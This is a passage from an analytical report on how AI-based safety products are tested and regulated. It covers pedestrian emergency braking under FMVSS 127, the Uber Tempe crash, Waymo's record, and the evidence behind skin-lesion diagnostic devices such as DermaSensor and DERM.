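NHTSA runs the tests on a dry, straight and nearly level track, without rain, snow or fog, and avoids driving towards a low sun. A car could therefore pass without being tested in several common driving conditions. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in which the company's supervised driving system was operating in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian.

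The standard defines daylight as at least 2,000 lux and darkness as at most 0.2 lux. Dusk falls between those limits, as do most lamplit streets, at perhaps 5 to 20 lux. A network that detects people at both extremes probably detects most people at intermediate light levels, but street lamps produce glare and patchy shadows that neither test includes.

The required tests use the child dummy only by day, and the public datasets contain almost no examples of children at night, so neither would be likely to reveal a detector's weakness with this group. The tests also include no wheelchair users, groups, or people pushing prams or bicycles, and the car never turns a corner into someone's path. A network trained mainly on upright adults walking alone would be better prepared for the tests than for a real street.

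FMVSS 127 also requires a car to brake whenever it is about to hit any pedestrian, not just the dummies in the table, at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h. But this broader requirement has no pass mark of its own, so a regulator would probably learn of violations only from crashes and complaints.

Two further tests check for false alarms by driving the car at 80 km/h, one over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks and the other between two parked cars. The car passes if its emergency system adds no more than 0.25 g of braking, about a third of the braking force in a hard stop.

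These runs can expose a system that always reacts to metal plates, but not one that brakes for nothing once every 10,000 miles. A million cars with that fault, each driven 10,000 miles a year, would have a million false activations annually. The causes would also vary. Truck drivers have told regulators that emergency brakes reacted to the shadow of an overpass or to a guardrail on a bend, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trucking magazine report. Heavy trucks are outside FMVSS 127 and behave differently from cars, but cars pass the same overpasses and guardrails. A manufacturer has to look for such errors in ordinary driving.

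### The proposal to move the deadline

FMVSS 127 gives major manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031, with small manufacturers following a year later. The notice of proposed rulemaking allows 60 days for public comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule. Land Line nevertheless reported the change as settled, writing that major automakers "now have until" 2031, and NHTSA itself titled its announcement of the proposal *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

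NHTSA based the proposal on preliminary tests of 2025 models, which had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency was more optimistic in 2024, when it reported that many 2019 and 2020 models could repeatedly avoid the pedestrian dummy, even at speeds above those in its existing procedures. It also reported that one car it tested had met every requirement of the new standard.

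These results can all be true. One successful car shows that engineers can meet the standard, and an older car may avoid a dummy repeatedly in some scenarios while failing in others. NHTSA argued in 2024 that it did not need to show that every car already passed, because the law allows it to set standards that force manufacturers to improve. It has since become less confident that the remaining cars will meet the standard by 2029. In its notice, quoted by Land Line, NHTSA worried that manufacturers might be unable to certify, and therefore to sell, some vehicles.

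The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large manufacturers, challenged the standard in court in January 2025. The court has paused the case at the government's request, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The Alliance says compliance is practically impossible with current technology, and objects in particular to the requirement to avoid other vehicles at speeds of up to 100 km/h. Its president, John Bozzella, welcomed the proposed delay but also wants the standard changed, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. He argues that the current version would make cars brake unpredictably and confuse their drivers.

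Safety groups see no need to give manufacturers more time to comply with the automatic emergency braking (AEB) rule. In Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), the group's president, Cathy Chase, points out that manufacturers already had more than five years and that about 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. She also finds it odd that the government is delaying this standard while speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking. When the industry sued, Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* argued more narrowly that performance varies between models and many systems do not reliably protect pedestrians at night.

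NHTSA's test results support Consumer Reports on the facts, since the reason for testing cars in the dark is that they struggle there. The results could also support a delay if requiring cars to react sooner would make them brake unnecessarily. The announcement gave no failure rates by speed or lighting, so outsiders can't tell whether most cars fail narrowly or by a wide margin. NHTSA has asked manufacturers and the public for data on false braking, which would help settle Bozzella's objection.

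Delaying the standard by two years would also lead to about 720 additional deaths over the lifetimes of the non-compliant cars sold in that time, if NHTSA's estimate of 362 lives saved a year is right and no manufacturer complies early. The agency estimated that the standard would cost $354 million a year, or just under $1 million for each life saved, without counting the 24,321 injuries it expected the standard to prevent or lessen each year.

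### Consumer ratings and reflective clothing

Ratings programmes test cars that the law already allows manufacturers to sell, and publish the results for buyers. They can add new scenarios faster than regulators, but manufacturers can still sell a car with a poor rating.

NHTSA's ratings programme was due to start testing pedestrian braking with 2026 models, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). NHTSA postponed the change to 2027 models after the Alliance asked for more time. The Brake Report's *Tesla Model Y Clears NHTSA's New Brake-Centric ADAS Tests* reported that the Model Y has already passed the new test, but the result covers only cars built from 12 November 2025. The build date matters to buyers because a change of software or hardware can alter the result without changing the car's name. Passing does not establish that the car meets FMVSS 127, which has its own tests.

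Euro NCAP, the European ratings organisation, tests more kinds of movement than FMVSS 127 does. Its scenarios include an adult running out at 8 km/h, a child emerging from behind parked cars at 5 km/h, and an adult walking along the road ahead. Most of the crossing tests use car speeds of 10 to 60 km/h. Euro NCAP also has the car turn across a pedestrian's path at a junction and reverse towards someone behind it. It awards points across these tests, and in some of them a car can earn part of the score by slowing down before it hits the dummy. Buyers can therefore distinguish a car that brakes late from one that never reacts, which they couldn't do from a pass or fail result, but a car can hit the dummy in several tests and still get a good overall score.

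Euro NCAP reorganised its ratings in 2026 into safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and care after a crash. Pedestrian braking falls under crash avoidance. The tests still use standard dummies so that results are comparable across laboratories, but this also lets manufacturers tune their systems to a particular figure in particular clothes, as researchers once fitted pedestrian detectors to popular benchmarks.

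The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, showed in January 2025 how much clothing can affect pedestrian detection. Its researchers drove three 2023 vehicle models at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult dummy crossing in the dark, and changed the dummy's clothes and the street lighting between runs. The clothes included an all-black outfit, a reflective jacket, and reflective strips placed like those on a road worker's uniform.

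| Car | Result over all the runs |
|---|---|
| Subaru Forester | Avoided the dummy in all but one run |
| Honda CR-V | Hit the dummy in 84% of runs |
| Mazda CX-5 | Hit the dummy in 88% of runs |

When the dummy wore reflective strips, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all, although a developer could easily assume that reflective clothing helps a car detect pedestrians because it helps human drivers. The network may have been trained on very few images of people whose outline is mostly bright stripes, and the camera's exposure may turn the stripes into featureless white patches. IIHS identified the condition that caused the failures but, without access to the software, could not identify the component responsible.

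Three cars are too few to show how common the problem is, but the Forester's result shows that 2023 technology could avoid it. The people most exposed include road workers and police officers, who wear reflective clothing because they work near traffic. A manufacturer that tested its car only with the FMVSS 127 dummies would probably miss the fault.

### What braking systems have done on real roads

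Despite these gaps, pedestrian braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27%, according to IIHS estimates based on crash records and cited in the final rule on FMVSS 127. This large benefit supports the earlier argument for introducing emergency braking before it works in every condition.

The 27% figure is an average across conditions. In the 2022 IIHS study it comes from, Jessica Cicchino found no sign of a benefit on unlit roads in the dark, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. Deaths may therefore fall by a smaller percentage than crashes, because many pedestrians die in the dark and high-speed impacts are more often fatal.

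The study compared cars with and without the system, so it measured the combined effect of the sensors, the software, the brakes and the driver. When a driver notices a pedestrian first and prevents the crash, there is no record of whether the system had detected the pedestrian. The cars in the study also date from before 2022. Newer cars may do better at night, though NHTSA's preliminary tests suggest that many 2025 models still have difficulty.

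### What driverless cars have to show

A driverless car must decide how fast to approach a school as well as when to brake, with no driver to catch its mistakes. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body whose rules many countries use to approve vehicles, adopted a regulation on automated driving. It requires evidence about the manufacturer's organisation, the vehicle's design and the vehicle's behaviour in use, rather than prescribing a few scenarios and a pass mark.

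The manufacturer needs a safety management system, documented procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility for them and controlling changes throughout the vehicle's life. If an engineer retrains a pedestrian detector, for example, these procedures should specify which tests the company repeats and who may approve the release. The manufacturer must also present a safety case for the vehicle.

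It supports that case with simulation, track tests and road tests. Track tests use real sensors and brakes but cover only a few arranged situations. Simulation can vary those situations, and public roads add unplanned ones.

The regulation requires simulations to be credible, so the manufacturer must show that its simulations match reality closely enough for their purpose. It might run the same encounter on a track and in the simulator, then compare when the system detects the dummy and where the car stops. Agreement for an adult in dry weather would not justify trusting the simulator for a wheelchair user in rain, because reflections and spray may affect the real sensors in ways the simulator does not model.

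After release, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles and report safety problems, so approval doesn't depend on testing having found every problem. The approach still depends heavily on the assessor, because the regulation sets no maximum miss rate for pedestrians and even a large set of tests can omit a group of people. The regulation also does not replace American law, under which manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of applying for government approval.

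ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may be working as designed when it fails to detect a person in a dark coat. The standard calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. In the IIHS experiment, the reflective strips were the triggering condition.

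ISO 21448 classifies driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For known hazardous situations, the developer must improve the design, restrict the system's use, or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer must also search for unknown hazardous situations, which it can do by analysing past crashes, varying conditions in simulation, and driving in places chosen for their variety. Engineers can then test directly for the situations they find.

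The developer can never count what remains unknown, so it can only set a target for the remaining risk and argue from its search that the system probably meets it. The Good–Turing estimate described earlier could help, since a search that keeps finding new types of encounter is not finished, even if the car handled them all safely.

ISO/PAS 8800, the December 2024 specification behind the dataset requirements described earlier, extends this work to AI. Under it, developers should also record where their data came from and how the data changed. If a new triggering condition is found in cars on the road, the developer should check whether the training and test data contained it, and correct both if necessary. The specification does not set how many children or wheelchair users a dataset needs, so an assessor has to examine the number a company chose and its reasons for choosing it.

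### The death in Tempe

The best-documented death caused by an automated test car shows why a manufacturer must examine the whole vehicle. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's sensors and driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, published its findings in November 2019.

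The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, so she was roughly 110 metres away, and a car braking hard from that speed could stop in about 35 metres. The software therefore had ample time to act, but it first labelled her as a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software discarded her previous positions when predicting her path, so it didn't recognise that she was steadily crossing the road. It was also designed to account for pedestrians only at crosswalks.

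At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted that the car would hit her. Uber's engineers had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such situations, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. By then the car could no longer avoid the collision, and the design did not allow full emergency braking just to make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently with 0.2 seconds left.

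Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was in control, to stop the two systems from interfering with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising its operators poorly, and criticised Arizona's lack of oversight. It listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, probably influenced by drugs, as another contributing factor.

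Testing the system on single images might not have revealed the danger. The sensors had found an object in the right place, so if engineers had scored location alone, they would have counted several successful detections. Scoring the labels too would have revealed errors, but not that the system erased the object's history each time it changed the label. The engineers needed a test that the car could pass only by stopping for someone pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk.

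### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's robotaxis have the most extensive record of driving without anyone behind the wheel. In a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared human driving with the 56.7 million miles Waymo's cars had driven in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The fleet has since driven several times as far, and Waymo continues to publish updates.

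Waymo employees wrote the study, and their choice of benchmark could affect the result. They compared Waymo's crashes with human drivers' crashes in the same areas and on the same broad kinds of road, which is much fairer than using the national average. They also increased the human figures because, by a federal estimate, about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo has to report far more of its own crashes, so some adjustment is reasonable. Without the adjustment, the 92% reduction would be about 88%.

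Koopman and Widen's criticism of using average drivers as the benchmark also applies, since many cars in the benchmark lack automatic pedestrian braking. If all of them had a system that prevented 27% of pedestrian crashes, the IIHS figure, Waymo's reduction would fall from 92% to about 89%. Neither change comes close to removing Waymo's advantage. Sober, attentive drivers in new cars would be a harder benchmark for Waymo to beat, but nobody has separate mileage figures for them.

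The confidence interval around such a percentage depends mainly on the number of crashes. If human drivers would have injured pedestrians in 40 crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis did so in three, the reduction is 92.5%, but chance variation in the three crashes alone gives a 95% interval of about 78% to 98%. Such a result would be strong evidence that the fleet injures fewer pedestrians, but three crashes are too few to determine whether the cars are equally safe for children and adults.

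A low injury rate also doesn't show how the fleet's death rate compares, because the fleet could in principle prevent many minor injuries while causing a few additional severe ones.

### Children near schools and buses

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during school drop-off. The child ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle and had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to below 6 mph before the impact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

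The encounter closely resembles the FMVSS 127 test with the child and the parked cars, and by Waymo's account the detector reacted quickly. But NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street with a school, children and double-parked vehicles. A careful driver might have been going more slowly before any child was visible. The comparison at 14 mph assumes that the human driver would have approached at the same speed as the car, so it can't show whether that speed was cautious enough.

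Waymo's cars have also illegally passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025 after an incident in Atlanta. Austin's school district then reported at least 19 such violations, some after Waymo had updated its software. In December the company recalled the software on more than 3,000 vehicles, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. No child was hurt in the Austin incidents.

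A count of injuries would miss these violations, but they are still evidence of risk, since a child who crosses in front of a stopped bus relies on other vehicles to wait. The district found them by reviewing footage from cameras on buses in Austin. Elsewhere, the same behaviour might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### What road mileage leaves unknown

Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries is good evidence about the safety of complete vehicles in the places where they drove, but it doesn't measure the performance of any one perception network. Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, so the lidar may detect a person whom a camera network misses. The car may also be travelling slowly enough for the person to step out of the way. In either case, the crash record would not show that the network had missed someone.

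A manufacturer with a camera-only car therefore can't rely on Waymo's result, even if it uses a similar network. Waymo also has to be careful about applying the result to its own new equipment. Its sixth-generation system, announced in 2024, has 13 cameras, down from 29. The newer cameras may be better, and Waymo can test them against recordings from the older cars, but most of the 56.7 million miles were driven with the older equipment. To judge the network separately from the rest of the system, an assessor would need records of the pedestrians that each type of sensor missed, including those that another sensor detected in time.

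A new city also changes the inputs. The detectors that Hasan and colleagues trained on footage from Los Angeles made several times as many errors on European streets as detectors trained locally. Those were research models with a single camera, so their error figures don't apply to Waymo, but Waymo faces the same risk. Different crosswalks, snow on the sensors, unfamiliar clothing or local driving habits could each affect performance. Even an object the engineers know about, such as a school bus, can be effectively new to the software.

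The first months in a new city will not show whether a fleet injures fewer pedestrians than human drivers would. At the invented human rate above, 40 injury crashes in 56.7 million miles, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 49% chance of injuring nobody in its first million miles. The fleet would have to drive about 4.3 million miles without injuring a pedestrian before the company could rule out, at the usual 95% level, that it was as dangerous as human drivers. Until then, the company is relying on its record elsewhere and any tests it has run on local streets, and it should limit the number of cars and the conditions in which they drive to what that evidence supports.

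## Required studies and clinical results for skin-lesion products

Skin-lesion products are easier to check than pedestrian detectors because a pathologist can usually tell from a biopsy whether the product was right. A crash record doesn't show which pedestrians a car's cameras missed. Regulators can therefore ask for measured sensitivity and specificity before a skin-lesion product goes on sale. How much evidence they want depends on who will use the product and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

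### What the United States requires

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices follow general rules, and most need no review before sale, according to an FDA briefing paper. Class II devices must also meet "special controls", requirements written for one type of device. The maker of a class II device usually has to show that it is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. A class III device needs full approval based on its own evidence.

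Until 2026, products that help dermatologists assess suspicious lesions were in class III. An FDA order published in Federal Register's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) moved them to class II from 24 April 2026. The maker must now:

- show that doctors diagnose more accurately with the device than without it;
- show that the device alone flags at least 90% of lesions that are likely to spread, such as melanomas, or justify a lower figure;
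- justify the specificity, for which the order sets no minimum;
- test on lesions that typical users selected, and report results by age, body site and skin type;
- state on the label for whom the device may not work or has not been validated;
- keep collecting data after release, unless the FDA decides that the earlier evidence is enough.

The order doesn't specify how certain the 90% has to be. A device that flagged 27 of 30 melanomas would have an estimated sensitivity of 90%, but the lower limit, calculated as in the earlier example of 20 melanomas, would be only 76%. The device would have to flag 29 melanomas out of 29 to raise the lower limit above 90%.

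MelaFind, which the FDA approved for dermatologists in 2011, had a specificity of 10%, and its maker discontinued it after it led to unnecessary biopsies, according to Dermatology Times' *AI-Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care*. Because there is no minimum specificity, a similar device could still meet the 90% rule. It would be more likely to fail the requirement to make doctors more accurate, though that would depend on how the maker chose to measure accuracy.

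The FDA consulted outside experts in July 2022, and most thought the agency had too little information to write adequate controls. Several wanted studies of how the devices perform in ordinary use. The FDA disagreed but added the requirement for data after release. All the experts wanted makers to test on all skin types. The FDA's meeting record also includes a concern that companies might lose the motivation to collect data from darker-skinned patients once allowed to sell their devices.

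| Intended use | FDA position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Helping a dermatologist assess a suspicious lesion | Class II since April 2026 |
| Helping another doctor decide on a referral | Class II since January 2024 |
| General screening or triage | Outside both categories; the FDA would want more data |
| Use by consumers on their own skin | Outside both categories |

In January 2025, the FDA also published draft guidance on all AI-enabled devices. It recommends that makers describe their training and test data and report performance by subgroup. Unlike the special controls, such guidance is not binding.

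### What Europe and the UK require

The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies diagnostic software by the worst harm that a decision based on it could cause. Such software is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could lead to surgery or a serious decline in health, and class III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, an independent certification body has to examine the evidence before the maker can apply the CE mark and sell the product. The regulation sets no minimum sensitivity, which leaves much to that body's judgement.

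The EU AI Act will add duties, including representative data and human oversight. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs independent certification. These duties were due to apply from August 2027, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

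Great Britain accepts CE-marked devices, so a company can sell there with its European certificate. Getting the National Health Service (NHS) to use the product is a separate step. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether new technologies are worth using, and may attach conditions.

### From stored images to patient outcomes

Developers usually test first on stored images, as with the DDI collection, but such collections often leave out blurred pictures and patients with no clear diagnosis.

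A silent trial, or shadow mode in a clinic, shows how often staff take unusable pictures and how many patients fall outside the intended use. The same study can also be a prospective accuracy study, in which researchers decide, before enrolling anyone, which patients are eligible, what threshold the product will use and how they will confirm each diagnosis.

A randomised trial assigns patients or clinics by chance to care with or without the product, then compares the patients' outcomes. An accurate flag doesn't help the patient if the doctor ignores it or the appointment is six months away, and only this kind of trial reliably measures the whole sequence from flag to outcome.

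Such trials have to be very large. Suppose a product reduces the share of melanomas that are more than 1 mm thick at diagnosis from 30% to 20%. A trial needs about 290 melanomas in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 2% of suspicious lesions are melanomas, that means about 29,000 lesions across both groups. Companies more often run reader studies, in which doctors judge the same images with and without the product's output. These studies show how the output affects doctors' decisions, but the decisions don't affect any patient's care.

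### DermaSensor

On 12 January 2024, the FDA authorised DermaSensor as the first skin-lesion device for doctors who aren't dermatologists. It helps them decide whether to refer patients aged 40 or over with lesions they already find suspicious. Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc. · QZS · Jan 12, 2024 · General, Plastic Surgery* contains the FDA's summary of the evidence, which comes from studies the maker ran.

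With DermaSensor, the doctor touches a probe to the lesion. The probe shines white light into the skin and, instead of taking a photograph, measures how much light scatters back at each wavelength. A machine-learning classifier uses these measurements to output "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", and gives each "Investigate Further" result a score from 1 to 10.

Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well products that use photographs work. The probe supplies its own light and touches the skin, so the device avoids many of the lighting, focus and distance problems that affect cameras. However, it samples only the spot under the tip and can't detect an irregular border. Skin pigment also absorbs light, so skin tone could still affect the readings. The study design is a more useful comparison, since a maker of an image-based product could copy it.

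In the main study, 30 primary-care doctors at 22 sites in the US and Australia enrolled 1,005 patients with 1,579 suspicious lesions. They scanned every lesion with the device without seeing its result and biopsied all of them, and at least two specialist pathologists checked each diagnosis. The device flagged 95.5% of the high-risk lesions, while the doctors, using their own judgement, flagged 83.0%. The device's specificity was 20.7%, compared with 54.2% for the doctors.

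| Confirmed diagnosis | Lesions | Flagged by the device |
|---|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 90 | 88 (97.8%) |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 86 | 84 (97.7%) |
| Severely atypical mole | 19 | 18 (94.7%) |
| Melanoma | 29 | 24 (82.8%) |
| Low-risk lesion | 1,355 | 1,074 (79.3%) |

The overall sensitivity mostly reflects the two carcinomas, which are more common than melanoma and less likely to spread. The device missed ten high-risk lesions, including five of the study's 29 melanomas. It flagged melanomas only slightly more often than low-risk lesions, but with so few melanomas, the 95% interval for melanoma sensitivity runs from 64% to 94%. In a separate study, the device found 42 of 44 melanomas with a specificity of 32.5%, according to Dermatology Times' *FDA Clears DermaSensor Device for Skin Cancer Detection*.

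The result also depends on how the maker groups the lesions. Among patients aged 40 or over, the device flagged 37 of 41 melanomas and severely atypical moles combined (90.2%). Its result for melanomas alone, at all ages, would have needed a special justification under the 90% rule the FDA now applies to dermatologists' devices.

One of the study's two main targets was low. It required sensitivity and specificity to total more than 100%, and a device that flagged lesions at random would average exactly 100%. For a fairer comparison, the doctors' threshold can be set so that they, like the device, would catch 95.5% of high-risk lesions. Their specificity would then be about 9%, less than half the device's.

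Of the study's 1,005 participants, 276 had Fitzpatrick skin types IV to VI, including 18 with type VI. The figure of 276 probably overstates how many had dark skin, because 976 participants described themselves as white, including at least 247 of the 276. Only seven participants were Black.

The participants with skin types IV to VI had 12 melanomas or severely atypical moles. The device flagged ten and the doctors eight. The FDA said this suggested a margin of safety, but the difference is only two lesions, and the 95% interval for the device's detection rate runs from 52% to 98%. The training data included only 11 patients known to have type V or VI skin. The device's instructions advise doctors to rely mainly on their own concern about a suspicious pigmented lesion on type IV to VI skin. They also exclude the device's use on lesions on the palms, on the soles and under the nails, sites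 that account for a larger share of melanomas in people with dark skin than in people with light skin.

In a test on 64 lesions, when one scan gave "Monitor", another scan of the same lesion agreed only 46% of the time. A doctor who repeated the scan would therefore have about an even chance of getting the opposite advice. When one scan was positive, another agreed 95% of the time.

The FDA (2024) required the maker to run a further study that included groups with few melanomas in the earlier research. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study* describes a company-funded study of 396 people with lesions suspicious for melanoma, assessed with and without the device. The study is open to people of any ethnic group but lists no minimum number with darker skin. If its participants have the same mix of skin types as the main study, about 109 will have types IV to VI. Even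 if one in ten of those people has a melanoma, the study will add only about 11 melanoma cases in darker skin. BiotechHunter's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study* lists April 2027 as the end of main data collection, more than three years after the device went on sale.

### Melanomas that nobody counts

Biopsying every lesion, as the DermaSensor study did, avoids a common error called verification bias. This error occurs when a product's output affects which patients get the test used to check that output.

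Suppose a product assesses 10,000 lesions, including 200 melanomas. It flags 1,960 benign lesions and 160 of the melanomas, so its true sensitivity is 80%. The table shows what researchers would find under three biopsy policies.

| | Biopsy every lesion | Biopsy only flagged lesions | Biopsy flagged lesions and a random tenth of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | 10,000 | 2,120 | 2,908 |
| Flagged melanomas found | 160 | 160 | 160 |
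| Unflagged melanomas found | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 100% | 97.6% |

If doctors biopsy only the flagged lesions, the 40 missed melanomas are left out of the calculation and the product's sensitivity appears to be 100%. In the last column, the researchers also biopsied one in ten unflagged lesions and found four melanomas. These represent about 40 missed cases, so the corrected sensitivity is 160 out of 200, or 80%. This estimate is imprecise because, by chance, the four cases could easily have been two or eight. The true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 61% to 94%.

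Few clinics would biopsy 788 people whose lesions raised no concern. A practical alternative is to follow unflagged patients for a year or two, for example by searching cancer registries. This finds many of the missed melanomas, but it may not catch slow-growing ones, and a few of the melanomas it finds will have appeared after the test.

A study's results depend on which lesions it enrols, even if it biopsies all of them. DermaSensor's classifier, while the company was still tuning it, had a specificity of 20.6% on benign lesions that doctors had chosen to biopsy and 33.0% on suspicious ones that they had not. DermaSensor (2024) reports a specificity of 61% in a company study where patients chose the lesions. A buyer who compares two products by specificity therefore needs to know who chose the lesions in each study.

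### DERM in the NHS

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, analyses photographs. It has a CE mark as a class III device, the highest risk class. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) assessed its use on adults whom family doctors have already urgently referred for suspected skin cancer.

Staff photograph the lesion using a smartphone with a dermoscopic lens, and DERM assigns it to a category such as melanoma or benign. If a lesion has features of more than one category, DERM assigns it to the most serious. A dermatologist reviews any lesion that DERM classes as cancer or pre-cancer. If DERM classes the lesion as benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without a clinician checking the result, and receives advice on what to do if the lesion changes.

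In August 2024, NICE's draft, NICE's *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), called for more research before the NHS used DERM. The final guidance of May 2025 instead allowed its use for three years while the company gathers evidence. NICE updated the sections on evidence in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged. The main conditions are:

- a healthcare professional must review the results of people with black or brown skin;
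- the services must monitor DERM's accuracy regularly;
- the company must confirm every year that it is collecting the agreed evidence, or NICE may withdraw its support.

NICE found that DERM may detect cancer about as accurately as dermatologists do from photographs or in person. But most of the evidence came from people with white skin. A small amount of data suggested that DERM was also accurate on black or brown skin, but its sensitivity on dark skin in NHS use remains uncertain, and NICE wants more data before relying on this finding.

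The condition about skin tone applies to "black or brown skin" in NICE's wording, but the company's founder, Daly, describes it in *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS* as applying to Fitzpatrick types V and VI. A patient with brown skin of type IV would get a review under NICE's wording but perhaps not under Daly's.

Clinician review also helps detect DERM's errors. When DERM classes a dark-skinned patient's lesion as benign and a clinician disagrees, a biopsy can show which assessment was correct. A white patient with the same result may be discharged without review, so a missed cancer would go unrecorded unless it was diagnosed later. Services need to follow up these automatically discharged patients, or verification bias will make DERM seem more accurate than it is.

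### Apps for consumers

Consumer apps reached the market before most of this evidence existed. *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues, BMJ, 2020) found only nine studies, covering six apps. The studies were small and of poor quality. Clinicians usually chose the lesions and took the pictures, so the studies did not test how the public would use the apps.

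Two of the apps, SkinScan and SkinVision, had CE marks. The only study of SkinScan included 15 lesions, five of them melanomas, and the app missed all five. Even this small sample was enough to rule out a sensitivity above about 45%. In two studies with 252 lesions, SkinVision had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78% for cancers and pre-cancers. The reviewers concluded that people could not rely on such apps to detect all skin cancers, and that the certification rules of the time did not protect the public adequately.

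These figures are out of date, because companies have since retrained their networks and the EU has tightened its rules. In a later Dutch study, *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection evaluated in a population based setting* (2023), Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues compared insurance claims for 18,960 users of the SkinVision app with those for 56,880 similar non-users. Over a year, 6.0% of users had a claim for a cancer or pre-cancer, compared with 4.6% of non-users. For benign moles and growths, the figures were 5.9% and 1.7%.

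The app may therefore have led to the discovery of additional cancers and to about three times as many extra claims for benign lesions. But people with a worrying mole are more likely to download the app, so some of both increases would probably have occurred without it. Insurance claims also can't show how many people the app wrongly reassured, because people who don't see a doctor make no claim.

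More recent results from clinics don't show whether a product works for consumers. With DermaSensor, a doctor chooses the lesion and holds the probe. DERM analyzes dermoscopic images of lesions that a family doctor already found suspicious. A consumer product needs its own prospective study, in which ordinary people choose and photograph their own marks and researchers then examine every participant, including those whose marks the product classified as harmless.

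### Doctors and products working together

DermaSensor's maker ran three reader studies in which primary-care doctors looked at photographs of lesions and decided whether to refer the patient, with and without the device's result.

| Reader study | Doctors | Sensitivity without and with the device | Specificity without and with the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types of lesion | 108 | 82.0% → 91.4% | 44.2% → 32.4% |
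| Mostly pigmented lesions | 77 | 80.5% → 86.3% | 45.7% → 35.1% |
| Lesions suggestive of melanoma | 118 | 73.7% → 81.8% | 44.2% → 38.6% |

In each study, the doctors caught more cancers with the device but also referred more benign lesions. Their specificity fell less than it would have if they had simply copied the device's output. In the second study, using the device led doctors to correct 248 decisions that would have missed a high-risk lesion, but also to change 49 correct referrals into misses.

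The second study also gives results by skin type for 25 melanomas and severely atypical moles. The doctors' average sensitivity rose from 72% to 81% on the 20 lesions from patients with types I to III, but fell from 56% to 52% on the five from patients with types IV and V. The overall improvement in sensitivity therefore came entirely from patients with lighter skin, though five lesions are too few to show that the device harms patients with darker skin.

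In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024), Groh, Badri and colleagues showed photographs of skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries. Without AI assistance, the dermatologists were right 38% of the time and the primary-care doctors 19%, even though they could name up to three diseases per photograph. Both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin.

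The doctors then saw suggestions from an AI system that was about equally accurate on light and dark skin. The suggestions raised the accuracy of both groups of doctors by more than a third in relative terms. Among primary-care doctors, however, accuracy rose more for light skin than for dark skin, so the gap between the two widened.

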